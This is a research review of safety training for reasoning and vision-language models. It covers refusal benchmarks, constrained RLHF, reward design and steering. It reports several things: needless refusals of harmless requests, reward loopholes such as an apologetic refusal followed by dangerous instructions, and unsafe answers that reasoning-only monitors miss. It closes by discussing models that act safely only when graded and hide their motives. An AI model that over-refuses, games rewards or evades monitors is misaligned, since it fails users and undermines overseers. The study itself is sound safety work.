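In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that RLVR can improve reasoning without weakening safety. In their theory, each response follows one of several paths, such as particular ways of reasoning. For a given prompt, path $r$ has probability $g(r)$ of earning the reward and probability $s(r)$ of being safe. They assume that training changes only how often the model takes each path, not these two probabilities.

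As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ reweights the original probabilities, here those of the paths:

$$p^*(r)=\frac{w(r)\,p_{\text{ref}}(r)}{\sum_{r'}w(r')\,p_{\text{ref}}(r')},\qquad w(r)=e^{g(r)/\beta}$$

The resulting change in the probability of a safe response is

$$\Delta_{\text{safe}}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(s(r),w(r)\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[w(r)\big]}$$

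The covariance is positive if safer paths tend to earn more reward and negative if they tend to earn less. If safety and reward are independent, it is zero and training leaves safety unchanged. Cho and colleagues argue that well-designed rewards can achieve this independence, for instance by giving zero reward outside the intended task. A request for help with a crime has no correct numerical answer, so every path earns zero reward and all the weights are equal.

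Safety can fall when reward and safety are not independent. Suppose a model answers a prompt cautiously half the time, with a 40% chance of reward and a 90% chance of being safe. Otherwise it works the problem out in full, with a 60% chance of reward and a 60% chance of being safe. Its responses are therefore safe 75% of the time at the start. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the best policy works the problem out in full 73% of the time, and safety falls to 68%. With $\beta$ at 0.001, the value the researchers used for their largest model, it does so almost always, and safety falls to 60%.

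The paper also proves a limit on how much safety can change in cases like this one, but the limit depends on how far the policy moves. In the example with the weaker penalty, the limit is 100 percentage points, which is uninformative because no probability can change by more than that.

The larger gap between the theory and actual training is that the formula treats every prompt separately. In a real network, an update that improves the model's algebra can also change how it responds to a request for help with a crime, and a KL penalty computed on the algebra questions doesn't directly prevent this. The theory shows that the reward need not favour unsafe answers, but whether training weakens refusals as a side effect has to be tested.

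### What happened to refusals in text models

Cho and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models on 1,418 harmful prompts before and after training. On average, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 points after SFT. The table shows the results on I-BeaverTails, which supplied 1,000 of the prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
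| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR on mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on mathematics, GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% |
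| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% |

RLVR damaged the 32-billion-parameter model's safety much less than SFT did. But the claim that RLVR maintains safety depends on an average that Qwen2.5-Math-7B pulls down, because that model started out very unsafe and improved a lot. On this benchmark, harmful responses became more common in the other four RLVR models. The 32-billion-parameter model gave 58 more, too many to attribute to chance, though its results on the four smaller benchmarks hardly changed.

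The SFT models were also trained on different data. They learned from reasoning written by other models, so they may have picked up those models' tendency to answer rather than refuse. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of imitation from the effect of the particular examples.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured unsafe answers in successive 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, and the results help locate the change. The Instruct branch answers directly, while the Think branch reasons at length first.

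| Version of Olmo 3 | Unsafe on SORRY-Bench | Unsafe on AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The Think branch was already less safe than the Instruct branch after SFT. The later stages, which also included preference training, changed the Think branch's rates by less than two points. On AILuminate, safety fell more in those stages for the Instruct branch than for the Think branch. The paper cautions that the two branches also differ in data and objectives, so reasoning training may not explain the gap.

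Reinforcement learning can do worse than SFT on safety measures other than refusals. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared text reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones.

| Group | Toxicity | Stereotyped responses | Refusals of harmless moral questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 17.7% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| SFT on reasoning | 41.9% | 4.5% | 82.7% |
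| GRPO and similar methods | 31.4% | 14.4% | 15.8% |
| Distillation from a stronger model | 20.3% | 10.5% | 32.0% |

SFT raised toxicity and needless refusals the most, while the GRPO group produced the most stereotypes. But the groups overlap, which weakens the comparison. DeepScaleR, one of the GRPO models, started from a model that had already learned to reason by distillation, so some of the harm attributed to GRPO may have come from that earlier step.

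Kini and colleagues suggest that models lose these behaviours when training moves them far from the instruction-tuned version. On questions about current events, the distance, measured by KL divergence, was 294 for an SFT model and 8.5 for DeepScaleR, which fits the idea that SFT is more disruptive. On prompts that test for toxicity, the two were closer, at 474 and 346. Longer responses also accumulate more small differences, so some of the distance may reflect length.

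### Captions in place of images

To measure how much images contribute to the problem, Lou and colleagues replaced each picture with a caption written by Qwen2.5-VL-72B. This made most of the eight models they tested safer. For example, the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MM-SafetyBench fell from 66.5% to 48.2%. The researchers conclude that models recognise harmful intent more easily in text.

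The Llama base model was an exception. Its attack success rate rose from 38.5% to 58.5% on MM-SafetyBench and from 5.7% to 44.3% on JailBreaKV, and its SIUO score fell from 37.1% to 22.5%. LLaVA-CoT, which started from that model, became less safe on JailBreaKV but safer on the other two tests.

The captions also change the comparison between reasoning models and their base models. The table gives attack success rates on MM-SafetyBench.

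| Base model and reasoning model | Base, images | Reasoning, images | Base, captions | Reasoning, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and LLaVA-CoT | 38.5% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B and R1-Onevision | 66.5% | 79.6% | 48.2% | 65.0% |
| Kimi-VL and Kimi-VL-Thinking | 47.7% | 61.5% | 57.6% | 55.7% |
| InternVL2.5-8B and MM-Eureka | 59.6% | 60.1% | 48.6% | 50.2% |

LLaVA-CoT is 33.8 points less safe than Llama with images, but only 1.6 points less safe with captions. Llama's resistance seems to depend on the image, and LLaVA-CoT's training removed most of that advantage. The largest safety loss in the evaluation is therefore partly due to Llama's unusual starting point. R1-Onevision's loss is different because it also appears with captions.

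A caption may state a harmful detail that the model would have missed in the picture, or leave out a detail that makes a request dangerous. Kimi-VL-Thinking's lead over its base model on SIUO shrank from 10.9 points to 4.3 when captions replaced the images, so some of its skill at noticing danger may come from visual details that the captions left out.

### Harmless reasoning before a harmful answer

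Lou and colleagues also judged the reasoning and the answer separately. On FigStep, 46.6% of responses from QVQ-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, had safe reasoning but an unsafe answer, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would miss all of them.

| Model | Unsafe answers missed on FigStep | Unsafe answers missed on MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| QVQ-Preview | 66% | 10% |
| Skywork-R1V | 44% | 5% |
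| R1-Onevision | 41% | 2% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 36% | 4% |

These percentages are calculated from the paper's counts and assume that the monitor detects every harmful statement in the reasoning. The difference between the benchmarks is large. On FigStep, the models often did not discuss the harmful subject while reasoning, and the harmful details first appeared in the answer. Reasoning counts as "safe" here if it contains nothing harmful, even if the model did not recognise the danger and decide to refuse.

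In other responses, the model recognised the danger but answered anyway, after describing the request as fictional, educational or hypothetical. This reasoning is easier to catch because the model mentions the danger in it.

A model can also give a safe answer after unsafe reasoning, as Kimi-VL-Thinking did in 25.8% of its responses on MM-SafetyBench. Lou and colleagues attribute these cases to the model correcting itself. The correction protects the user only if the reasoning stays hidden, since harmful instructions in visible reasoning are as usable as those in an answer.

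### Tests of newer models

Most of the models in *Think in Safety* were small research models from early 2025. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, some of them larger and newer, on 3,801 image-text pairs that vary in how openly the image and the text each show harmful intent. It tested three of the models both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Harmful answers without reasoning | Harmful answers with reasoning |
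|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 14.7% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 11.3% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12.8% | 14.0% |

The rows measure different things. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is one model with a reasoning mode that users can switch on, so its row shows the effect of reasoning before answering. Alibaba trained the two versions of Qwen3-VL separately, so their row also reflects differences in training. Llama 3.2 has no reasoning mode. The version with reasoning may be LLaVA-CoT, whose developers released it under a similar name. If so, the first row repeats an earlier result on new prompts. Results worsen much less with reasoning for the two larger models, by 1 to 4 points.

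Newer models were not always safer. Gemini 3 Pro, a commercial model from late 2025, gave harmful answers to 34.4% of the prompts, compared with 11.9% for the older Claude 4 Sonnet. Only 17.2% of Gemini's reasoning contained harmful content, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss many of its harmful answers. For Qwen3-VL-235B with reasoning, harmful content was more common in the reasoning (19.6%) than in the answers.

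A model can also give few harmful answers because it misunderstands the prompts. When the text was harmless on its own, 93% of responses were relevant with openly harmful pictures, but only 50.8% were with neutral ones. With neutral pictures, the model may often have failed to connect the picture with the text, so it neither noticed the danger nor gave a useful answer.

*DeepSight* (2026) found a small difference in the other direction. Reasoning models had an average safety rate of 56.3% on its multi-modal tests, compared with 53.8% for other models. The two groups contain different models, so a few strong reasoning models could account for the gap. Models at every level of safety did worse when the tests included images.

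Developers report further progress in 2026. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra handles difficult requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. It says the improvement extends to severe cases where the danger comes from the context rather than an explicit request. SIUO uses pictures to test how models handle this kind of danger. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 responds harmlessly to most single harmful requests and has one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models.

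Both statements are about harmful requests in general. Since *DeepSight* found that safety fell when tests added images, good results on text may overstate how safely a model handles images. Running the same image tests on these models with different amounts of reasoning would show whether the drawback seen in Claude 3.7 Sonnet has disappeared.

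## Reinforcement learning as safety training

Developers can reward safety directly instead of relying on a model's refusals to persist through reasoning training. The simplest way would be to train on annotators' overall preferences between pairs of responses, as in ordinary RLHF, but a single preference then has to cover both helpfulness and harm.

Suppose a user shares a photograph of the bottles under a kitchen sink and asks which ones to mix for a stronger cleaner. One response refuses in a single sentence, and another recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which produces a poisonous gas. An annotator who thinks mainly about harm will prefer the refusal, while one who wants the question answered may prefer the recommendation. A reward model trained on both annotators' preferences blends their priorities, so it could give a middling score to either a safe but useless response or a detailed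 but dangerous one. A policy could raise its average score by becoming more helpful on most prompts and more dangerous on a few.

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates the two judgements. It adapts Safe RLHF, a 2023 method for text models, to models that read images.

### Two labels for each pair

The researchers first built a dataset, BeaverTails-V, that covers 20 kinds of harm:

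1. GPT-4 suggested search terms for each kind of harm, and people filtered the images that a search engine returned.
2. An open vision-language model wrote eight prompts for each image, using both ordinary instructions and jailbreak strategies, which try to get around a model's refusals.
3. Several models answered the resulting 32,000 prompts. The researchers picked one response to each prompt at random and paired it with the response least similar to it.
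4. Each pair received one label for the more helpful response and a separate label for the safer one.

Responses also received a safety score from -3 to 3. Bare refusals scored 0 or 1, and responses that warned the user and explained the danger scored 2 or 3. In describing this step, the paper cites evidence that GPT-4o labels data as accurately as people do, which suggests that much of the "human feedback" mentioned in its title came from a model.

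A reward model learns from the helpfulness labels with the usual pairwise loss. A cost model learns from the safety labels, and a higher cost means more harm. The pairwise loss fixes only the difference between two scores, while a safety limit needs a point at which a response stops being acceptable. The cost model's loss therefore has a second part:

$$L_C=-\log\sigma\big(C(y_h)-C(y_l)\big)-k\big[\log\sigma(s_hC(y_h))+\log\sigma(s_lC(y_l))\big]$$

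Here $y_h$ is the more harmful response and $y_l$ the less harmful one, $C$ is the cost given the image and question, and $k$ weights the second part. The label $s$ is 1 for a harmful response and -1 for a safe one, which pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of safe ones below it. If the bleach recipe has a cost of 2 and the refusal a cost of -1, the refusal adds 0.31 to the bracketed part of the loss. Adding 10 to both costs would raise the refusal's contribution to 9.

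The cost model needed more data than the reward model. With 5,000 examples, it identified the safer response 54.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, while the reward model reached 82.2% on helpfulness. With 15,000 examples, the cost model's accuracy rose to 79.3%, and doubling the data added only about one point. At that size, it put 89.7% of responses on the correct side of zero, the limit that the rest of the method relies on.

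### A limit on harm and an adjustable weight

The stated goal is to maximise the expected reward while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(y,x)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(y,x)\le 0\ \text{ for all } x \text{ and } y$$

where $x$ is the image and question together and $y$ is a response from the policy. The algorithm solves a different problem, which uses the average reward $J_R$ and the average cost $J_C$:

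$$\min_\theta\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda J_C(\theta)\big]$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much a unit of cost counts against a unit of reward, as in the constrained training of robots. It changes during training according to

$$\lambda\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}\big(\lambda-\alpha(b-J_C),\,0,\,\nu_{\max}\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $b$ is the cost limit and $\nu_{\max}$ is the highest value that the multiplier can take.

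Suppose the multiplier is 0.5, the step is 0.1, the limit is 0 and the measured cost is 0.8. The new multiplier is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.58, so harm counts for more in the next update. If the cost then falls to -0.3, the multiplier drops to 0.55 and helpfulness regains some weight.

The policy itself learns through PPO, with the combined advantage

$$A=\frac{A_R-\lambda A_C}{1+\lambda}$$

If a response is one unit more helpful and one unit more harmful than expected, a multiplier of 0.58 gives it a combined advantage of 0.27, so training still makes it more likely. Training discourages such a response only when the multiplier exceeds 1.

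Ji and colleagues' main change to the text method is the upper bound on the multiplier, which could otherwise grow until the model collapsed. In their runs, the multiplier rose quickly to the bound, stayed there while unsafe responses became rarer, then oscillated and finally fell to zero. They also tried fixed multipliers on Qwen2-VL-7B, but the results depended heavily on the chosen value, and some runs produced gibberish. With the adjustable multiplier, the win rates for helpfulness and safety both stayed near 70% whatever the starting value.

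The bound also weakens the constraint, because once the multiplier reaches its maximum, the algorithm can't penalise harm more strongly, even if the average cost is still above the limit. The paper's appendix gives a different update rule, which changes the logarithm of the multiplier, with no stated bound. With the numbers above, this rule would give 0.52 instead of 0.58, so anyone reproducing the method has to check which rule the code uses.

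### Harm that an average lets through

Like the collision limit for robots, a limit on average cost can allow rare but serious harm. If nine responses out of ten have a cost of -1 and the tenth has a cost of 8, the average is -0.1, which meets the limit. Adding warnings to the nine safe responses can lower their costs further, which allows the tenth to have an even higher cost.

The original Safe RLHF has the same property. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) write its limit as an expected cost and call this a soft constraint. They list two stricter successors for text models: HC-RLHF, which requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. Either would address the example above better than a limit on average cost, but both still depend on a cost model that can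 misjudge a response.

### Results against single-objective training

Ji and colleagues trained three 7-billion-parameter models. GPT-4o compared each trained model's responses with the original model's, so a win rate of 0.5 means no change. The table gives the safety results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on BeaverTails-V.

| Training | Labels it used | Safety win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Helpfulness | 0.235 |
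| DPO | Safety | 0.793 |
| PPO | Safety | 0.957 |
| Safe RLHF-V | Both | 0.579 |

Training on helpfulness alone made the model much less safe. Safe RLHF-V made it somewhat safer and much more helpful, with a helpfulness win rate of 0.770. But PPO trained on safety labels alone improved safety much more, and DPO on safety labels was also safer than Safe RLHF-V on all five of the paper's benchmarks. The gap with PPO was smaller on another model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, where the safety win rate was 0.580 for Safe RLHF-V and 0.594 for PPO on safety alone.

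A model can easily be safe but unhelpful, as one of the paper's baselines shows. LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with RLHF-V, which uses people's corrections of false passages, scored 0.562 for safety but only 0.110 for helpfulness. Safe RLHF-V avoids that outcome, which is the best evidence for using separate labels.

The abstract reports that safety improved by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%. These appear to be relative gains over a win rate of 0.5, which would mean win rates of about 0.67. A win rate doesn't measure how often a model causes harm, because a dangerous response can win against a more dangerous one. GPT-4o judged the comparisons and apparently helped label the training data, so part of the gain may reflect the kinds of refusals GPT-4o rates highly.

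### When the text already reveals the danger

A multi-modal safety dataset should teach a model to recognise danger in images. If the question is "how do I use this weapon to hurt someone", the model can learn to refuse without using the image. Researchers call this visual leakage, because the text reveals the danger that only the image should show.

Ji and colleagues attacked two untrained models with and without images to test how much the images matter. SPA-VL is a 2024 dataset of preferred and rejected answers about safety. The table shows attack success rates.

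| Dataset | LLaVA-1.5-7B, text only | LLaVA-1.5-7B, with image | Qwen2-VL-7B, text only | Qwen2-VL-7B, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL | 21.3% | 40.1% | 4.0% | 10.8% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 4.1% | 23.3% | 0.2% | 12.1% |
| BeaverTails-V | 34.9% | 56.5% | 3.6% | 27.6% |

Safe RLHF-V concludes that images matter little in the older datasets and more in its own, BeaverTails-V. The image does add the most percentage points to the success rate on BeaverTails-V, but the order changes when the image's contribution is measured as a share of that rate. For LLaVA, the text alone accounts for 62% of the success rate on BeaverTails-V but only 18% on MM-SafetyBench.

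The test also can't distinguish prompts that need their image from prompts whose text already reveals the danger. Without a picture, a model gives few harmful answers to "how do I make this?" because the question is meaningless. It also gives few harmful answers to an openly violent question, because it refuses. Both kinds of prompt lower the text-only rate of harmful answers. A better test would check whether a classifier can tell from the text alone that a request is dangerous.

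VLSBench, another 2024 benchmark, focuses on visual leakage. Safe RLHF-V's safety win rate on VLSBench was 0.605 for Qwen2-VL and 0.534 for LLaVA-1.6, the lowest of the five benchmarks for both models. These results are consistent with safety training relying partly on the wording of the question, although the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

*Safe in Its Own Words* gives more direct evidence that a model's caution about text may not extend to images. It tested LLaVA-CoT by telling it that the request was harmful and that it should refuse. Attack success fell from 55.6% to zero when the request was in text, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% when the same request was inside the image. The comparison isn't an exact match, because the text version had no image, which switches off this model's multi-modal reasoning. Many later training sets take their questions from SPA-VL and may inherit its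 leakage.

### Supervised examples of safe reasoning

The Think in Safety dataset trains a model on worked examples of reasoning about danger, rather than through reinforcement learning. Lou and colleagues took questions from SPA-VL and VLGuard, an older safety dataset with short answers. Qwen2.5-VL-72B described each image in words. DeepSeek-R1, which reads only text, then reasoned about the description using written safety guidelines for areas such as law and medicine. Another model and human annotators removed poor examples, leaving about 4,400.

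SFT on this data made R1-Onevision much safer. The table compares it with SFT on other data.

| Training data for R1-Onevision | Attack success on FigStep | Attack success on MM-SafetyBench | SIUO safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | 79.6% | 17.3% |
| VLGuard | 36.6% | 27.2% | 45.5% |
| SPA-VL | 30.0% | 35.3% | 42.5% |
| Think in Safety, answers only | 20.8% | 16.4% | 63.5% |
| Think in Safety | 15.8% | 21.8% | 71.3% |

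The answers account for most of the improvement. The reasoning helped further on FigStep and SIUO but made the model less safe on MM-SafetyBench, where the extra reasoning sometimes led it to treat a request as neutral. SPA-VL is designed for preference training, but Lou and colleagues used it for SFT, so its row doesn't show what preference training on SPA-VL would achieve. The closest comparison is DPO on the safety labels of BeaverTails-V, which gave LLaVA-1.5-7B a safety win rate of 0.762 on SPA-VL's test prompts.

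Before the training, R1-Onevision's unsafe answers on FigStep often followed unsafe reasoning. Afterwards, 15.6% of all responses combined safe reasoning with an unsafe answer, and only 0.2% were unsafe in both reasoning and answer. A monitor that read only the reasoning would therefore miss almost every remaining unsafe answer.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything would do very well on these attack tests, so researchers also need prompts that look dangerous but aren't. MOSSBench and MMSafetyAware contain such prompts. In one example from *Safe in Its Own Words*, a user shows a picture of people playing basketball and asks whether the sentence "Shoot!!" is safe. A model trained on the Think in Safety data recognised the sport in its reasoning but refused anyway, because "shoot" also has a violent meaning.

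The next table shows how LLaVA-CoT changed after SFT on different data. The attack rate is the average over FigStep and a small version of JailBreaKV, and the refusal rate is the average over the two tests with harmless prompts. The last column is the average over five ordinary visual tests.

| Training data for LLaVA-CoT | Attack success | Harmless requests refused | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 30.7% | 61.5 |
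| VLGuard | 0.5% | 93.2% | 60.3 |
| Think in Safety | 2.8% | 71.7% | 61.1 |
| Self-generated | 1.7% | 55.9% | 62.2 |

VLGuard nearly eliminated successful attacks by training the model to refuse almost everything sensitive. The model's ability scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would not notice the refusals.

*Safe in Its Own Words* attributes part of the over-refusal to the teacher. A model that imitates DeepSeek-R1's reasoning also learns when DeepSeek-R1 would refuse, which may not suit how the model itself interprets requests. The paper instead has the model write its own training examples. For an unsafe request, the model drafts some reasoning, revises it using a hint about the danger, and then writes an answer using separate guidance on what to decide. For safe requests, it answers as usual. Ordinary SFT then trains the model on all of these responses.

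Without any guidance, training on the model's own responses left attack success at 51.4%. Guiding the reasoning reduced it to 29.9%, and guiding the decision as well reduced it to 1.7%. Over-refusal fell unevenly, however. On MOSSBench, the model still refused 54.3% of harmless requests, compared with 61.3% after training on the original Think in Safety data and 16.3% before any safety training.

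### Rewarding a correct judgement of safety

Reinforcement learning can penalise needless refusals directly. *SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a reward that a program can compute. GPT-5 labelled 3,000 image-text pairs, rating the image, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe, and the researchers dropped uncertain cases. During training, the model must state its own three judgements while reasoning, then answer or refuse.

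If the format is correct, the reward is

$$R=0.5\,R_{\text{tag}}+0.5\,R_{\text{behaviour}}$$

If the model judges the combination of image and text correctly, $R_{\text{tag}}$ is 0.5, plus 0.25 each for correct judgements of the image and the text separately. $R_{\text{behaviour}}$ is 1 if the model also refuses an unsafe request or answers a safe one. If the model misjudges the combination, both parts of the reward are zero.

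In SIUO's hamburger challenge, the image and text are each safe, but their combination is unsafe. A model that mislabels only the text and refuses gets a reward of 0.875. One that labels the image, text and combination correctly but writes the requested slogan gets 0.5. One that labels the combination safe gets 0.

The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. A model judge gives the SIUO score, out of 100.

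| Training | SIUO safety score | Harmless requests refused on MOSSBench | Average of five ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 21.0% | 78.0 |
| VLGuard | 90.5 | 95.0% | 16.9 |
| Think in Safety | 88.8 | 64.0% | 52.0 |
| SafeGRPO | 94.3 | 20.0% | 78.8 |

SafeGRPO improved safety without increasing refusals or reducing ability. The collapse of the two supervised baselines is weaker evidence about SFT in general. Rong and colleagues explain that VLGuard's model stopped using the expected answer format, which would make even correct answers count as wrong. They also updated the whole language model for three epochs (passes through the data), while *Safe in Its Own Words* trained a small set of added parameters for one and a half epochs and found almost no loss of ability.

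A policy could exploit weaknesses in the reward. The program detects a refusal by searching for words such as "sorry" and "cannot", so a response that apologises and then gives dangerous instructions could count as a refusal. The explanation around the labels also does not affect the score. Because the researchers removed uncertain cases, the model trains on few cases near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where rewards in Yao's experiments failed most often.

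### Scoring the reasoning itself

*SaFeR-VLM* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model that reads the full response and scores the reasoning and the answer separately. The scores reflect logic, factual accuracy, use of the image and awareness of danger. An invented visual detail limits both scores to 4 out of 10. If a response is unsafe, the policy must explain what was wrong with it and write a new one, which then receives its own score.

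The researchers started with 159,000 examples and had seven vision-language models answer each one. They kept 10,000 whose responses were of moderate quality and varied a lot, which gives GRPO more to compare. GPT-4o-mini judged the results on six safety benchmarks, and a response counted as safe only if it received the highest mark.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.8% | 48.3% |
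| Qwen2.5-VL-3B after SaFeR-VLM | 70.2% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after SaFeR-VLM | 81.9% | 84.5% |

For the smaller model, rewarding only the answer raised safety to 58.6%. Adding the reasoning reward raised it to 63.8%, and then adding the corrections raised it to 70.2%. The helpfulness scores come from the same safety benchmarks, so they don't measure mathematical ability or refusals on a dedicated set of harmless prompts.

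When a response is unsafe, the method applies the GRPO update only to the explanation and the corrected version, so the model receives no direct penalty for the unsafe first attempt. The gain from adding corrections suggests that the skill of correcting responses carries over to first attempts, but a user would still see an unsafe first attempt before any correction.

### One model with reasoning on and off

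Some newer models let the user switch reasoning on or off. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Two Modes*, found that three such models were less safe with reasoning on, and that 25% to 31% of harmful prompts got a safe response in one mode and an unsafe one in the other. An attacker can choose the weaker mode, so the paper's method, DuoAlign, trains both modes together.

For each harmful prompt, the model writes four responses with reasoning and four without. A safe answer earns 0.6 and an unsafe one -1. If the answer is safe but the reasoning contains harmful content, the answer's tokens still get 0.6, but the reasoning's tokens get -0.4. Ordinary GRPO would give both the same credit. The judge also scores responses to harmless prompts, where refusing lowers the reward. To protect other abilities, the training mix includes general instructions and mathematics problems with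 checkable answers.

DuoAlign can also learn from a uniform group in which all four responses with reasoning are unsafe, because it uses the other mode as a reference. If all four responses without reasoning are safe, the standard deviation over the eight is 0.8, and each unsafe response receives an added advantage of

$$0.5\times\frac{-1-0.6}{0.8}=-1$$

Training then makes these responses less likely, although the group contains no safe example of reasoning to reinforce.

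The next table gives results for Qwen3.5-4B. USB-Hard is a difficult set of harmful prompts, and a prompt counts as handled safely only if both modes respond safely. For the harmless prompts from MOSSBench, both modes must answer.

| Training | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 86.5% |
| VLGuard, SFT | 91.7% | 3.7% |
| Think in Safety, SFT | 95.3% | 24.5% |
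| MIRage, SFT | 79.6% | 59.5% |
| SafeGRPO | 46.9% | 81.9% |
| DuoAlign | 67.6% | 81.6% |

DuoAlign has the best harmonic mean of the two columns, 74.0 against 68.1 for MIRage, another supervised method. This measure weights missed dangers and needless refusals equally. A developer most worried about severe harm might reasonably choose MIRage, since DuoAlign still fails on almost a third of harmful prompts in at least one mode. Wang and colleagues report that DuoAlign preserves reasoning and general abilities, but on the larger Qwen3.5-9B, the share of harmless prompts answered fell by 7.6 points.

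SafeGRPO's gain is much smaller in the retest than in its own paper. The retest uses harder tests and newer models, and it requires models to be safe in both modes, while SafeGRPO trained models that always reason. SafeGRPO's original tests also used average scores, on which the untrained model already did well. The retest shows that a model can score near 100 for safety on familiar benchmarks and still fail on many harder attacks.

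### Steering a model while it responds

Developers can also intervene while the model is reasoning, without retraining it. Ghosal and colleagues, whose short reminder restored most of R1-Onevision's resistance to attacks, use a safety reward model to score each reasoning step. If a step scores below a threshold, their program rejects it, inserts "Wait, think safely" and lets the model continue from there. Intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough.

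Without the reminder, even the best of 20 candidate steps stayed below the safety threshold, but two candidates were enough when it was added. The researchers chose the reminder's wording from GPT-4's suggestions, using 500 prompts from the same four benchmarks as the main tests, so the reminder may work less well on unfamiliar attacks.

On MathVista, accuracy fell only from 65.2% to 65.0%. Mathematics questions rarely trigger a safety monitor, so this result shows that the method preserves ordinary reasoning, but not how it handles the basketball question.

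D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, change the model's internal state instead. They find the direction in which that state shifts when the language model refuses a text request, then shift it in the same direction for image and video requests. This needs no dangerous images for training. They found that the shift can also make the model more likely to refuse safe images when its representations of images and text are poorly aligned, and they designed their method to limit this.

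The cost model can also be used at this stage. Chittepu and colleagues calculate a cost multiplier from a small set of prompts, sample several responses from an unchanged text model, and choose the one with the highest reward after subtracting the cost times the multiplier. Anyone with a copy of the model can skip this procedure, as they can with Han and Lee's policy for image generators.

### Safety that depends on being graded

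The models trained in these studies have at most about 11 billion parameters, and commercial laboratories reveal little about how they train larger ones on dangerous images. In their 2026 statements about refusals, OpenAI and Anthropic do not say whether they use a cost model for images, reward safe reasoning or rely on something else.

In every method that trains the model, a cost model or judge can score only the responses that the policy produces during training. A model that behaves safely because it expects to be graded would therefore receive the same rewards as one that avoids harm in all circumstances, and the multiplier would fall to zero for both.

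In Højmark's experiments, the honesty of the late version of o3 depended heavily on what it had learned its grader would reward. Penalizing harmful reasoning could teach such a model to leave its motives out of the text, making it harder to detect. Researchers could apply Højmark's method to a safety-trained model by training one copy on documents in which graders reward safe answers and another on documents in which they reward compliance. If the two copies then responded differently to the photograph of the cleaning products, the safety training would have taught the model to give whatever answers it expects its grader to reward.
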